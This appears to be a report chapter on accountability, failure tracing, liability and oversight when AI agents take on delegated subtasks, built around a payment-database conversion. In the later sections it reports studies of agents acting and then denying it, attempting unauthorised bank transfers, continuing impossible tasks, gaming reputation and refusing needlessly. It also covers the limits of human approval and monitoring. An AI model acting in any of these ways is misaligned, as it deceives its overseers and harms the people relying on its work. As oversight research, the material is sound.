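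*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) uses the terms of contract law to describe handing work to an agent. A delegator passes a duty to a delegate, who performs it for an obligee, the party entitled to the performance. Here the company is the delegator, agent A is the delegate and the customers are the obligees. In ordinary contract law, passing on a duty doesn't release the delegator unless the obligee agrees, so the company owes its customers the same whether A volunteered or an overseer picked it. How A was selected mainly affects who has to account for that choice.

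### The database failure under each arrangement

Under assignment, the record should show who chose the agent, what information they had and which agent did the work, so that an investigator can tell a bad choice from bad execution. Suppose a failure does four times as much harm as a success does good, and an overseer must choose between agent A, with 14 successes in 20, and agent B, with 18 in 20. A company that judged the overseer only by results would approve of choosing A, the bad decision, about 70% of the time and blame the overseer for choosing B, the good decision, about 10% of the time.

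A bad choice of agent doesn't explain every failure that follows it. If an overseer gave A 100 such conversions, about 30 would fail, and B would have failed in at most ten of those 30. The choice of A therefore accounts for between two-thirds and all of the failures, depending on how often the two agents fail on the same records. An investigator could settle a particular case by giving B the same conversion, but would need a backup of the original records, which could also be used to undo the failure.

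If agent A volunteered, the log contains its claim that it had a 95% chance of success. Whoever wrote the rule for accepting volunteers is accountable for the choice of A. The rule might, for example, give the subtask to the most confident volunteer above 80%. One failure doesn't show that A's claim was wrong, since one in 20 such claims should fail. But suppose A had also claimed 95% on each of its 20 earlier subtasks and succeeded on only 14. If those claims had been accurate, A would have had 14 or fewer successes only about once in 3,000 times. Whoever wrote the rule could have found this in the log before relying on A's number.

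The rule may also have been reasonable for the work its author had in mind. If one engineer wrote it for reversible jobs and another later added the payment conversion to the list, the second engineer was responsible for deciding whether the rule still suited the work. Similarly, whoever puts an irreversible subtask on a shared task list has chosen to give it to any free agent.

A company could divide answerability like this:

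| What went wrong | Who answers under assignment | Who answers under volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| An unsuitable agent got the subtask | Whoever chose it | Whoever approved the acceptance rule for this kind of subtask |
| The information about the agents was wrong | Whoever keeps the track records | Whoever decided to trust stated confidence |
| The brief left out partial refunds | Whoever wrote the brief | Whoever put the subtask on the list |
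| A suitable, well-briefed agent made a mistake | Whoever supplies or runs the agent | The same |
| Nobody checked before the deletion | Whoever gave the agent permission to delete | The same |

If an orchestrator made the choice or wrote the brief, the person who gave it that authority answers for it.

### When an overseer absorbs the blame

When subtasks are assigned, an investigator can identify who approved the assignment, but that may be the wrong person to blame. Suppose an orchestrator recommends A and a person clicks "approve", along with 80 other requests that day. After the loss, the log shows that this person authorised the conversion. Tomašev and colleagues warn against creating what Elish (2019) called a moral crumple zone, where a person with little control over the outcome takes the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

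The same problem can arise when agents work under a person's account, because A's deletion then appears in the log as that person's. Ibrahim and Li therefore want every agent to have its own identity and to act only on authority that a user has delegated to it.

An overseer can gradually lose real control when a long queue of requests encourages careless approval. Tomašev and colleagues also apply an older idea, the paradox of automation. As agents take over routine work, people step in only for the hardest cases, but they lose the skill to handle them because they no longer get routine practice. The overseer becomes less and less able to affect the outcome but still answers for it.

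As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues suggest making approval harder when the stakes or the uncertainty are high, for example by requiring a written justification, while letting routine requests through without interruption. They also suggest giving people some tasks that an agent could have done, so that people keep their skills. They did not test these measures.

A company can test whether its overseer has any influence by occasionally planting a bad assignment among the approval requests. An overseer who catches 80% of planted errors would miss three in a row less than 1% of the time. If the overseer approves all three, the company is not getting the oversight it claims to have, and whoever designed the approval process should answer for that.

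The crumple zone problem is a good argument against nominal overseers, but a weaker one against assignment in general. An overseer with time, good records and the power to refuse can fairly be held accountable for a choice. Volunteering can also create a crumple zone if a person has to approve every winning bid but can't assess it.

### When nobody seems to have decided

Under volunteering, there may be no obvious person to blame, because nobody chose agent A for the payment records. One engineer wrote the rule that the most confident volunteer wins, and another added the conversion to the list. A third wrote a prompt that encouraged agents to take the initiative, and the model's developer trained a model that overestimates its abilities.

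In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. IMDA, the authority behind Singapore's guidance on AI agents, likewise warns that accountability becomes diffuse when different parties handle different stages of an agent's life. Assigning subtasks doesn't prevent this, because a chain of orchestrators can also spread one decision over many small steps.

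In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can create a "responsibility gap", where nobody can fairly be blamed for what a machine does because nobody could predict or control it well enough. That excuse is weak for the payment conversion. Every model that Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated its success on programming tasks. An engineer who gives a high-stakes subtask to whichever agent states the highest confidence can foresee that this rule will sometimes pick the wrong agent, even without knowing when.

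An acceptance rule is also easier to test before a failure than an overseer's case-by-case judgement. An engineer can run the rule on past bids and results and discover that it keeps choosing A over B. Somebody has to run that test, though, and naming one owner for the rule, who must approve each kind of subtask it covers, would deal with much of the problem of many hands.

A company can decide in advance who will explain and repair a failure, without having to prove that this person was at fault. Naming an owner in this way doesn't settle who deserves moral blame, because the owner may have acted sensibly and been unlucky.

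### How well investigators can trace a failure

All of this assumes that somebody can find out what went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give an exact definition of the cause. Let *Z* be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run τ, replace one mistaken action with a correct one, and let the later steps adjust to the correction. Call the new run τ′. The mistake is decisive if

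*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0.

If several mistakes meet this test, the earliest one counts as the cause.

That choice suits debugging better than accountability. If A writes faulty refund code at step 12 and a checker passes it at step 30, the definition identifies A but not the checker, whose whole job was to catch such errors.

The definition can also give different answers for volunteering and assignment. Under assignment, the orchestrator's choice of A is a step in the log. If that choice was a mistake and choosing B would have prevented the failure, the orchestrator is the cause, because it chose A before A wrote any code. Under volunteering, the earliest mistake may be A's bid of 95%, since an honest 70% would have let B win. A is then blamed for both the choice and the work. The person who wrote the acceptance rule is not an agent in the log, so this method can never identify that person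 as the cause.

The definition also works only when agents act one at a time, so it doesn't fit a failure in which two agents claim the same subtask and write to the database at the same time.

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems to test how well language models can find the cause of a failure. An algorithm had assembled 126 of the systems, and people had designed the other, Magentic-One. The tasks were realistic questions that could require browsing the web or reading files.

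Tracing these failures was hard for people too. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours on them, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers and discussed those cases until they agreed. The "correct" answers in the Who&When benchmark are therefore a consensus and may contain errors.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using a model to find the mistake in a log. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step. On Magentic-One's failures, the best accuracy for the step was under 9%.

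Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested some on the same benchmark in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The short logs average nine steps and came from the systems that the algorithm assembled, while the long ones average 29 and came from Magentic-One.

| Model | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
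|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

Claude Opus 5 named the right agent but the wrong step in nearly half of the long logs. Identifying the step matters when one agent does several jobs. If the orchestrator was at fault, the step shows whether it chose the wrong agent, left something out of the brief or misread the result. Judging by the percentages, the test used only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so the 95% interval for the 82% figure runs from about 64% to 92%.

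Zheng and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't enough to solve the problem. They describe the strongest models as only modestly better than small ones on the long logs, but their results suggest a bigger difference. The best small model found the right step in 11% of the long logs, while the five models in the table found it in 25% to 39%. Models released since then may do better still.

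#### Information that models don't state

Zheng and colleagues also examined whether a model's internal activity can contain information about the failed step that is missing from its output. They recorded the internal activity of seven open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, as each model processed a log. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the failed step from that activity.

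With Qwen 7B, the probe found the right step in 48% of the short logs and 29% of the long ones, compared with 14% and 7% for the best of three ways of asking the model. Zheng and colleagues call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. They then strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that seemed to locate the failed step and the parts that wrote the answer. The accuracy of its stated answers rose to 30% on the short logs and 11% on the long ones.

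Some of the gap may reflect how the researchers measured it. The probe was trained on labelled failures, while the model had only its instructions. The probe might, for example, have learned where in a log failures tend to occur. The result also doesn't show that the strongest models have a similar gap. Their stated answers were already more accurate than the small models' best probes on both kinds of log.

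If the gap is real, access to a model's internals could help an investigation. A company that runs an open model can record the model's internal activity, while a customer who rents a closed model usually can't.

#### Effects on track records

Mistakes in tracing failures also affect who gets the next subtask. Suppose A causes 30 failures and B causes ten over the same number of jobs, and the investigation is right 80% of the time and blames the other agent the rest of the time. A's record will show 26 failures and B's 14. The difference shrinks from 20 to 12, and B looks 40% worse than it is. At the accuracy in the table above, a language model can help an investigator decide where to look first, but its answer should be checked before anyone uses it to change an agent's record or decide who pays.

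#### Comparing the two arrangements

Zhang and colleagues didn't compare how easy it is to trace failures under volunteering and assignment. In *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that a team's structure affects which failures people can observe and attribute, and that earlier surveys haven't explored this connection enough.

It's unclear whether an overseer's recorded reasons or the agents' recorded bids are more useful after a subtask fails. To test this, researchers could run the same jobs with assigned agents and with volunteers, and plant a fault in each run, such as an unsuitable agent, an incomplete brief or an error in the work. Investigators who saw only the logs would then try to identify the fault.

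### Passing liability along a chain

Failures are harder to trace when agents pass work on. Suppose the company's orchestrator hires agent B from a second firm, and B hands the refund records to agent C from a third. Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability should follow the contracts, so the company would hold B liable for the whole job, even if C made the mistake, and B would seek compensation from C.

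B would also have to check C's work and pass a signed report up the chain. The company would then check B's own work and whether B had checked C's properly. The signature proves who made the report, but not that it is accurate.

In a longer chain, the person who requested the work can't realistically check everyone involved. Tomašev and colleagues suggest adding liability firebreaks, points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person for new authority. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible tasks. In the payment conversion, a sensible place for one is just before the original records are deleted.

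An agent can't be sued, so its acceptance of liability is meaningful only if its owner, an insurer or a deposit backs it, and only if the agent was free to refuse the assignment. A firebreak therefore adds an element of volunteering to a system where an overseer assigns the work. Inside a single company, accepting liability moves no money because all the agents have the same owner, so the useful part of a firebreak is the requirement to stop and ask.

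#### How liability affects who volunteers

Liability affects which agents should volunteer. The break-even rule for taking a subtask also applies to an agent's owner, but the owner counts only the part of the loss it has to pay. If a success earns the owner 1 and a failure does damage of 4, an owner who pays for all of the damage needs a chance of success above 80%, while one who pays only 1 needs a chance above 50%. A succeeds 70% of the time, so if its owner pays only 1 per failure, the owner earns 0.4 on average while other people lose 0.9. Making the owner pay the full 4 removes the reason to volunteer A, as long as the owner knows A's true success rate and doesn't rely on its stated 95%.

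Full liability also requires an owner who can pay. If losing the records costs 49 but the owner has only 10, the owner gains on average once the agent's chance of success exceeds 91%, but the combined result for everyone affected is positive only above 98%. An agent with a 95% chance of success would therefore produce an average gain for its owner but an average combined loss of 1.5.

Tomašev and colleagues would deal with this partly through deposits. The agent's side puts money aside before the work starts. The work counts as successful unless the buyer challenges it within a set period and puts up a matching deposit. If the two sides still disagree, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides. An error that surfaces after the deadline affects only the agent's reputation. With a 30-day deadline, the company would have no claim on the deposit when customers complained after three months.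 A longer deadline would fix that but tie up the agent's money for longer.

### Legal duties in the EU and Singapore

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, override its output and stop it in a safe state. A stop button is useful for an irreversible subtask only if somebody has decided in advance what a safe state would be. For example, a half-converted database is in a safe state only if the original records still exist.

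*Article 26*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That should make it harder to shift blame for a failure onto an employee who had no power to prevent it. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and report serious incidents immediately. They must retain the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

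Neither article applies yet. According to the Future of Life Institute, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for the sensitive purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the delay covers the whole part of the Act that includes both articles. EU lawmakers made the change in a regulation dated 8 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists late technical standards for high-risk systems as one reason.

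The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their purpose, so a high-stakes subtask can fall outside these rules. A company's one-off conversion of its own payment records probably would, however much damage a failure did. Either volunteering or assignment by an overseer could satisfy the two articles, provided that competent people can intervene in time.

In January 2026, Singapore's government launched a framework specifically for AI agents. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) stresses that humans are ultimately accountable. IMDA advises organisations to clearly define each party's responsibilities. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* explains that the framework also calls for human approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions, and for audits of human oversight. The framework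 fits the payment conversion better than the EU's rules do, but it is guidance, so a company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring it.

A May 2026 update to Singapore's framework added best practices and case studies. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists multi-agent systems, agents from outside suppliers and excessive trust in automation among the subjects the update covers.

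### The minimum record

Whichever arrangement a team uses, an investigator needs at least the following:

1. The subtask. Keep the exact brief, the name of whoever wrote it, the estimated cost of failure and whether anyone can undo the work.
2. The candidates. Record each agent's own identity and exact model version, including those that declined or lost. Ramil and colleagues point out that thousands of agents can be structurally identical, and that somebody could secretly replace an agent's model with another.
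3. The information behind the choice. Save the bids and track records as they stood at the time, since both may change later.
4. The choice. Under assignment, record who chose and why. Under volunteering, record the version of the acceptance rule, who approved it and which kinds of subtask it covers.
5. The permissions. Note what the agent could read, change and delete, who allowed this and when the permission ended.
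6. The work. Keep every command, result and message, including any warning or objection that the agent raised.
7. The checks. Record who checked what, against which source, and whether they did so before the irreversible step.
8. The person or organisation that answers for the result. Agree on this before the work starts.

The record of the work should be as complete as possible. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, TraceElephant, which showed that access to full execution logs can substantially improve failure tracing. An agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for those logs because, as Tomašev and colleagues note, a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what happened inside it.

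Agents shouldn't be able to change the log of their own work. If an agent can delete payment records and the log is in the same database, one mistaken command could destroy both. Tomašev and colleagues want a permanent history of who delegated what to whom, which also prevents people from rewriting the reasons for a choice after it goes wrong.

Complete logs of the payment conversion can create a privacy problem because they would contain customers' details. A company could restrict access to those details, or log record numbers and totals instead of names and card data. It also has to decide how long to keep the logs. The EU's six-month minimum would be enough for an error that surfaces after three months, but if some customers ask for refunds only after a year, the company needs to keep the logs for more than a year.

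## Self-nomination with the decision left to an overseer

An agent and its overseer may each know something the other doesn't. The agent may know that a tool needed for the subtask is missing, and the overseer may know how often the agent succeeds when it states 95% confidence. A combined design uses both kinds of information. Agents nominate themselves or decline, and an overseer corrects their stated confidence and makes the decision. Smith's Contract Net Protocol had the same basic structure, but its sensor nodes' bids listed their positions and equipment, which the manager could accept without correction.

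### The procedure

For the payment conversion, the combined design could work like this:

1. Announce the subtask and its stakes. The overseer gives every agent the full brief, including the rule for partial refunds, and tells them that the deletion is permanent. Most models barely adjust their caution to the stakes, but an agent that knows them can still point out a specific danger.
2. Collect nominations, refusals and reasons. Each agent gives a probability of success and names whatever is most likely to go wrong. An agent that declines explains why. None of them sees the other replies.
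3. Correct the stated confidence. The overseer replaces each number with the agent's past success rate when it gave similar numbers for similar work. *Position* (2026), which argues for orchestrators that follow the rules of probability, likewise treats an agent's confidence as noisy evidence to calibrate against outcomes.
4. Apply the bar. A program compares the corrected numbers with the break-even probability. If no agent reaches it, nobody gets the subtask yet.
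5. Choose, or pass the decision to a person. The overseer picks the agent with the highest expected value. If the evidence is thin or an agent has raised a serious objection, a person decides, and can order a rehearsal first.
6. Grant only the permissions needed. The chosen agent can read the old records and write to the new database. Deleting the originals takes a separate permission, which a person grants after checking the copies. Tomašev and colleagues would also cancel an agent's access automatically if its reputation dropped suddenly or a monitor flagged suspicious behaviour.

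The correction has to come before the bar, because a bar applied to raw confidence could let in A and exclude B.

### An auction that corrects its bids

*Agora*, which researchers at the University of Birmingham published in July 2026, automates the middle of this procedure. A planner splits a question into at most four steps, and models bid for each step or small group of steps. To bid, a model reads a short description and replies with only a number between 0 and 1.

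The system corrects that number using public benchmark questions with known answers. It first finds the group of past tasks that most resembles the new one. It then rescales the model's confidence with settings learned for that group and sorts the result into a bin of similar values, which determines the corrected confidence *p̂*. The bid is

*b* = *p̂*^γ − β*C*,

where *C* is a cost from 0 to 1 that combines the model's price and slowness, β sets how much cost matters, and γ is above 0 and at most 1. The highest bid wins. In the main tests β was 0.001, so cost did little more than break ties.

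The correction made confidence far more accurate. For one Grok model, the expected calibration error fell from 0.222 to 0.023. The researchers then compared the auction with and without the correction, using two candidate models on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Single model | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
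| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| SPIQA (figures in papers) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (maths with images) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

Without correction, the auction scored below the single model on four of the five benchmarks, by as much as 4.0 points on MathVision. Correction raised it above the single model on all five, by 2.0 points on MathVision and 8.7 on SPIQA. Raw confidence was hardly better than chance at choosing between the models. Picking a model at random scored 50.0% on MathVision, slightly better than the raw auction, and 42.3% on SciCode, the same as the raw auction.

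The large gain on SPIQA came from two models with different strengths. Grok was better at finding the right figure and won 81% of those steps, while Qwen was better at strict reasoning and won about a third of the reasoning steps. An auction helps little if one model is better at everything.

SPIQA also resembled the calibration data, which included other questions from the same benchmark. On SciCode, where the calibration data came from competitive programming, the corrected auction gained only 0.2 points. When a subtask is unlike the calibration data, the researchers suggest defaulting to the strongest agent, or requiring a bigger lead before another agent can replace it.

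Some of the other gains are also weaker than they look. On AIME, the gain from correction is one problem out of 30. On MMLU-Pro, the 71.9% appears to include online updating, in which the system adjusted its correction after seeing the true answers. Without that, the auction scored 70.7%. The planner and the stronger model scored 70.0% with no auction, so bidding may have added only about 14 correct answers across the 2,000 questions tested.

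A further test on 500 multi-step questions is directly relevant to the choice between volunteering and assignment. The researchers scored answers by how much their wording overlapped with the correct answer.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Random choice of model | 50.4 |
| Auction, raw confidence | 51.4 |
| Assignment from the most similar past question | 54.1 |
| Auction, corrected confidence | 54.3 |

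The third method is pure assignment, because it uses past results and takes no bids from the models. It did practically as well as the corrected auction. The auction beat it on the three text benchmarks in the first table, but on two of those the auction also had the planner's help. *Agora* therefore gives good evidence that bids need correcting, but much less evidence that corrected bids are better than a good track record alone.

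### Changing the bid for a costly subtask

Agora's current bid formula is unsuitable for the payment database. Its exponent γ is meant to make the auction less sensitive to small differences between high confidences. With γ = 0.5, raising confidence from 95% to 99% adds 0.02 to a bid, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds 0.07. But if a failure loses 49 times what a success gains, using an agent with a 95% chance of success has an expected value of −1.5 times that gain, compared with +0.5 times for an agent with a 99% chance.

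A discount can also outweigh reliability. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated a job market that ranks bids by

reputation^0.6 ÷ price^0.4,

plus some random variation. If A's reputation were 70% and B's 90%, A would normally win by charging less than about 69% of B's price. That may be sensible for a product description, but not for a job where A's failures cost far more than the saving.

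For a high-stakes subtask, the overseer can instead rank agents by expected value, using the corrected confidence and subtracting the price. The overseer also needs to be able to reject every agent. Agora always awards the step to the highest bidder, however low the bid.

### What B's record can settle

An agent's overall success rate is a rough way to correct its bid. Suppose A stated 95% on ten of its 20 earlier subtasks and succeeded on nine, and stated 80% on the other ten and succeeded on five. Its overall rate is still 70%, but a new bid of 95% should be corrected to about 90%, which puts A level with B. If A had stated 95% on all 20, the same bid should be corrected to 70%, which favours B. To distinguish these cases, an overseer has to record each bid with its outcome.

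Ten bids are too few for a precise estimate, though. With nine successes in ten, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 60% to 98%, using the Wilson method, which suits small samples.

Even B's full record of 18 successes in 20 attempts doesn't settle whether it should take a subtask where a failure loses four times what a success gains. The threshold for such a subtask is a success rate of 0.8, and the interval for B's rate runs from about 0.70 to 0.97. B's expected value could therefore be anywhere from −0.5 to about +0.9. With 20 attempts, only a perfect record would put the whole interval above the threshold. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would need about 62 attempts to do so.

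If the only options are choosing B and leaving the work undone, an overseer who wants the best average result should still choose B. If every success rate was equally plausible at first, B's record gives about an 82% chance that its true rate is above 0.8, and choosing B has an expected value of about +0.3. The interval matters because the overseer can usually collect more evidence before deleting anything.

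Rehearsals on copies of the database could supply more evidence. If the overseer planned 13 rehearsals and B succeeded in all of them, B's record would be 31 out of 33, and the lower end of the interval would just pass 0.8. The rehearsals would need to vary, since running the same copy 13 times would mostly repeat one test, and they should include partial refunds and any unusual records in the live database.

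### Authority that grows with trust

Inside one company, the overseer can keep the records itself. In the bidding markets that Tomašev and colleagues favour, buyers would instead check an agent's credentials. These are signed statements from earlier clients or certifying bodies, for example that the agent completed a task to a given specification. Agents with a high reputation work with minimal intervention, while those that are trusted less work under spending limits and compulsory oversight.

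The weakness is that an agent can inflate its reputation with easy work. If A completes 80 trivial jobs, its record goes from 14 out of 20 to 94 out of 100. A now looks better than B. Its Wilson interval runs from about 0.88 to 0.97, entirely above the bar. The extra evidence is real, but it comes from a different kind of work. Under a scheme of growing authority, A would also get less supervision just as it started on the payment records.

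Separate records for each kind of work would stop this trick. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a "reputation card" for each kind, which gives more weight to recent results and to those that were strictly checked. In the paper's example, one agent has a 92% success rate on 500 debugging tasks but has done only ten security audits, which automated scanners checked. Another has an 85% success rate on 30 security audits that experts reviewed. For an audit of a financial program that handles $10 million, the system would select the second agent. That choice is sensible, although with only 30 audits, the uncertainty interval for the agent's success rate is roughly 68% to 94%. The paper describes the design but doesn't test it.

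Agents could still pick the easiest jobs of each kind. Something similar has happened in heart surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) studied public report cards on cardiac surgery in New York and Pennsylvania. The report cards improved the matching of patients with hospitals, but they also led providers to choose which patients they treated. On balance, care used more resources and health outcomes got worse, particularly for sicker patients.

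Assignment is useful even in a system built on volunteers. If the overseer hands out some reversible subtasks at random, agents can't choose the easy ones, so the results are a fairer measure of ability. The overseer can also record how many offers each agent turned down, because a 95% success rate is weaker evidence of ability if the agent declined nine offers in ten.

An agent's owner can avoid a bad record altogether by starting again under a new name. Chiu and colleagues calculate reputation as

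(*r* + *Wa*) / (*r* + *s* + *W*),

where *r* is successes, *s* is failures, *a* is the average for all agents and *W* is the weight given to that average. If *a* is 70% and *W* is 4, B scores 87%, A 70% and C 62%. A newcomer with no record scores 70%, so C's owner would gain by abandoning C's identity. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) warns that where new identities are cheap, one owner can also run several agents at once to manipulate their ratings.

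Starting newcomers below average would remove C's incentive, but it would make it harder for honest newcomers to get work. Chishti and colleagues suggest larger deposits, harmless trial tasks or demonstrations as ways for newcomers to get started. Without something like this, the same agents may keep getting the work. In the simulation by Chiu and colleagues, agents with the best reputations won a disproportionate share of the jobs when each agent could do many at once. Jobs were spread more evenly when there were more kinds of work and agents had a separate reputation for each.

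A language model acting as overseer may also settle on a favourite too early. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) had models delegate each of 50 successive tasks to one of two agents, one better than the other. The models typically settled on one agent within a few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one. A standard algorithm that tries the less familiar option usually found the better agent. An ordinary program is therefore a better choice than a language model for deciding which agent gets the trial work.

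### Whether an assigned agent may decline

An overseer could choose B from the records, without asking for volunteers, and still let B turn the subtask down. The best reason to allow this is that B may find a problem that isn't in any record, such as a missing tool. A refusal before the work starts does little harm, while a failure afterwards could destroy the company's payment history.

But agents often miss such problems. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made 1,036 tasks impossible by removing tools that every successful attempt had used. They told each model to judge whether it could do the task and to stop if it couldn't. GPT-5.5 carried on with 23.5% of the impossible tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9%. Carrying on until the task failed used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping early.

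In a second arrangement, one model planned the task and decided whether it was possible, and another would carry it out. Separating these roles helped a great deal.

| Model | Impossible tasks continued, working alone | Impossible tasks continued, as planner for another model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.5% | 12.6–17.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.3% | 15.8–19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 57.8% | 2.6–4.1% |

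Cheng and colleagues think planning helps because the planner has to list the abilities a task requires before any agent calls a tool. The low rates alone don't prove good judgement, since a planner that stopped every task would score 0%. But they are a good reason to ask separately, perhaps of a different agent, whether the task can be done with the available tools.

The main argument against letting agents decline is that they will sometimes be wrong to do so. Suppose one subtask in ten is impossible and an agent refuses 76.5% of those, as GPT-5.5 did. If it also refused 10% of the possible ones, fewer than half of its refusals would be justified. Refusals cause delay, and if the old payment system stops working on Friday, delay may be worse than a risky attempt. An agent that is free to decline can also avoid hard work to protect its record.

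These objections are stronger against a final veto than against a right to object. The overseer can let an agent decline before the work starts, require a reason, and decide how to respond. If the agent lacks a tool, ordering it to proceed is pointless. If it declines because it estimates a 60% chance of success, the overseer may know that 60% is good enough given the deadline, and can overrule it and take responsibility for that decision. The refusal should appear in the agent's record, but not as a failure. The agent would still have to obey an order to stop.

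The overseer also can't rely on an agent's account of whether it held back. Liu and colleagues found that in 2.6% of the runs where agents should have held back, they took the action and then denied it, and in another 17.8% they did no harm but never reported the problem. GPT-5.1 acted and then denied it in about one in ten of the runs that involved changing something. Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. Once an agent declines, the overseer should withdraw its access and check the log.

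### Extra queries, delay and approval by habit

Agora asks each eligible agent how confident it is about each subtask. With 20 subtasks and ten eligible agents for each, that is 200 queries. The agents reply with only a number and the queries can run at the same time, so the overseer waits only until the last reply arrives or the deadline passes. Asking for reasons takes longer. The overseer can reduce the number of queries by first shortlisting a few agents based on their records.

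Tomašev and colleagues argue that short, predictable tasks of little importance should skip this process, because the effort of arranging the work could outweigh its value. For the payment conversion, if a failure loses four times what a success gains, choosing B over A gains as much on average as one successful conversion, so a few hundred short queries are well worth making.

Ensuring that a human overseer pays attention is harder. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming tool approved 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the company also had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught it. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

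An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so combining the two would have raised the rate to just under 90%. But Anthropic was arguing for its own checker, and the testers' own code was not at risk. An engineer about to delete a company's payment records may well read more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

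Other research finds that people stop reading approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and traced 105 partly to weaknesses in user review. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request hid what mattered, usually by showing a command without its effect on the files. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests because of fatigue and time pressure. An overseer shouldn't take a long run of approvals as evidence that a person trusts the agent, let alone that the agent deserves that trust.

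People seem to take more care over bigger decisions. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but the gap is some reason to ask people fewer, broader questions.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, uses a similar rule. By default, its agents can edit files in the user's project without asking. They always need approval to submit a computing job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. They also need approval to edit the user's files outside the project, because such an edit could change their own permissions.

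For the payment conversion, a person might decide only whether B should do the work and whether B may delete the originals. The deletion request should state in plain words how many records would be deleted, whether a backup exists and what happened in the last rehearsal.
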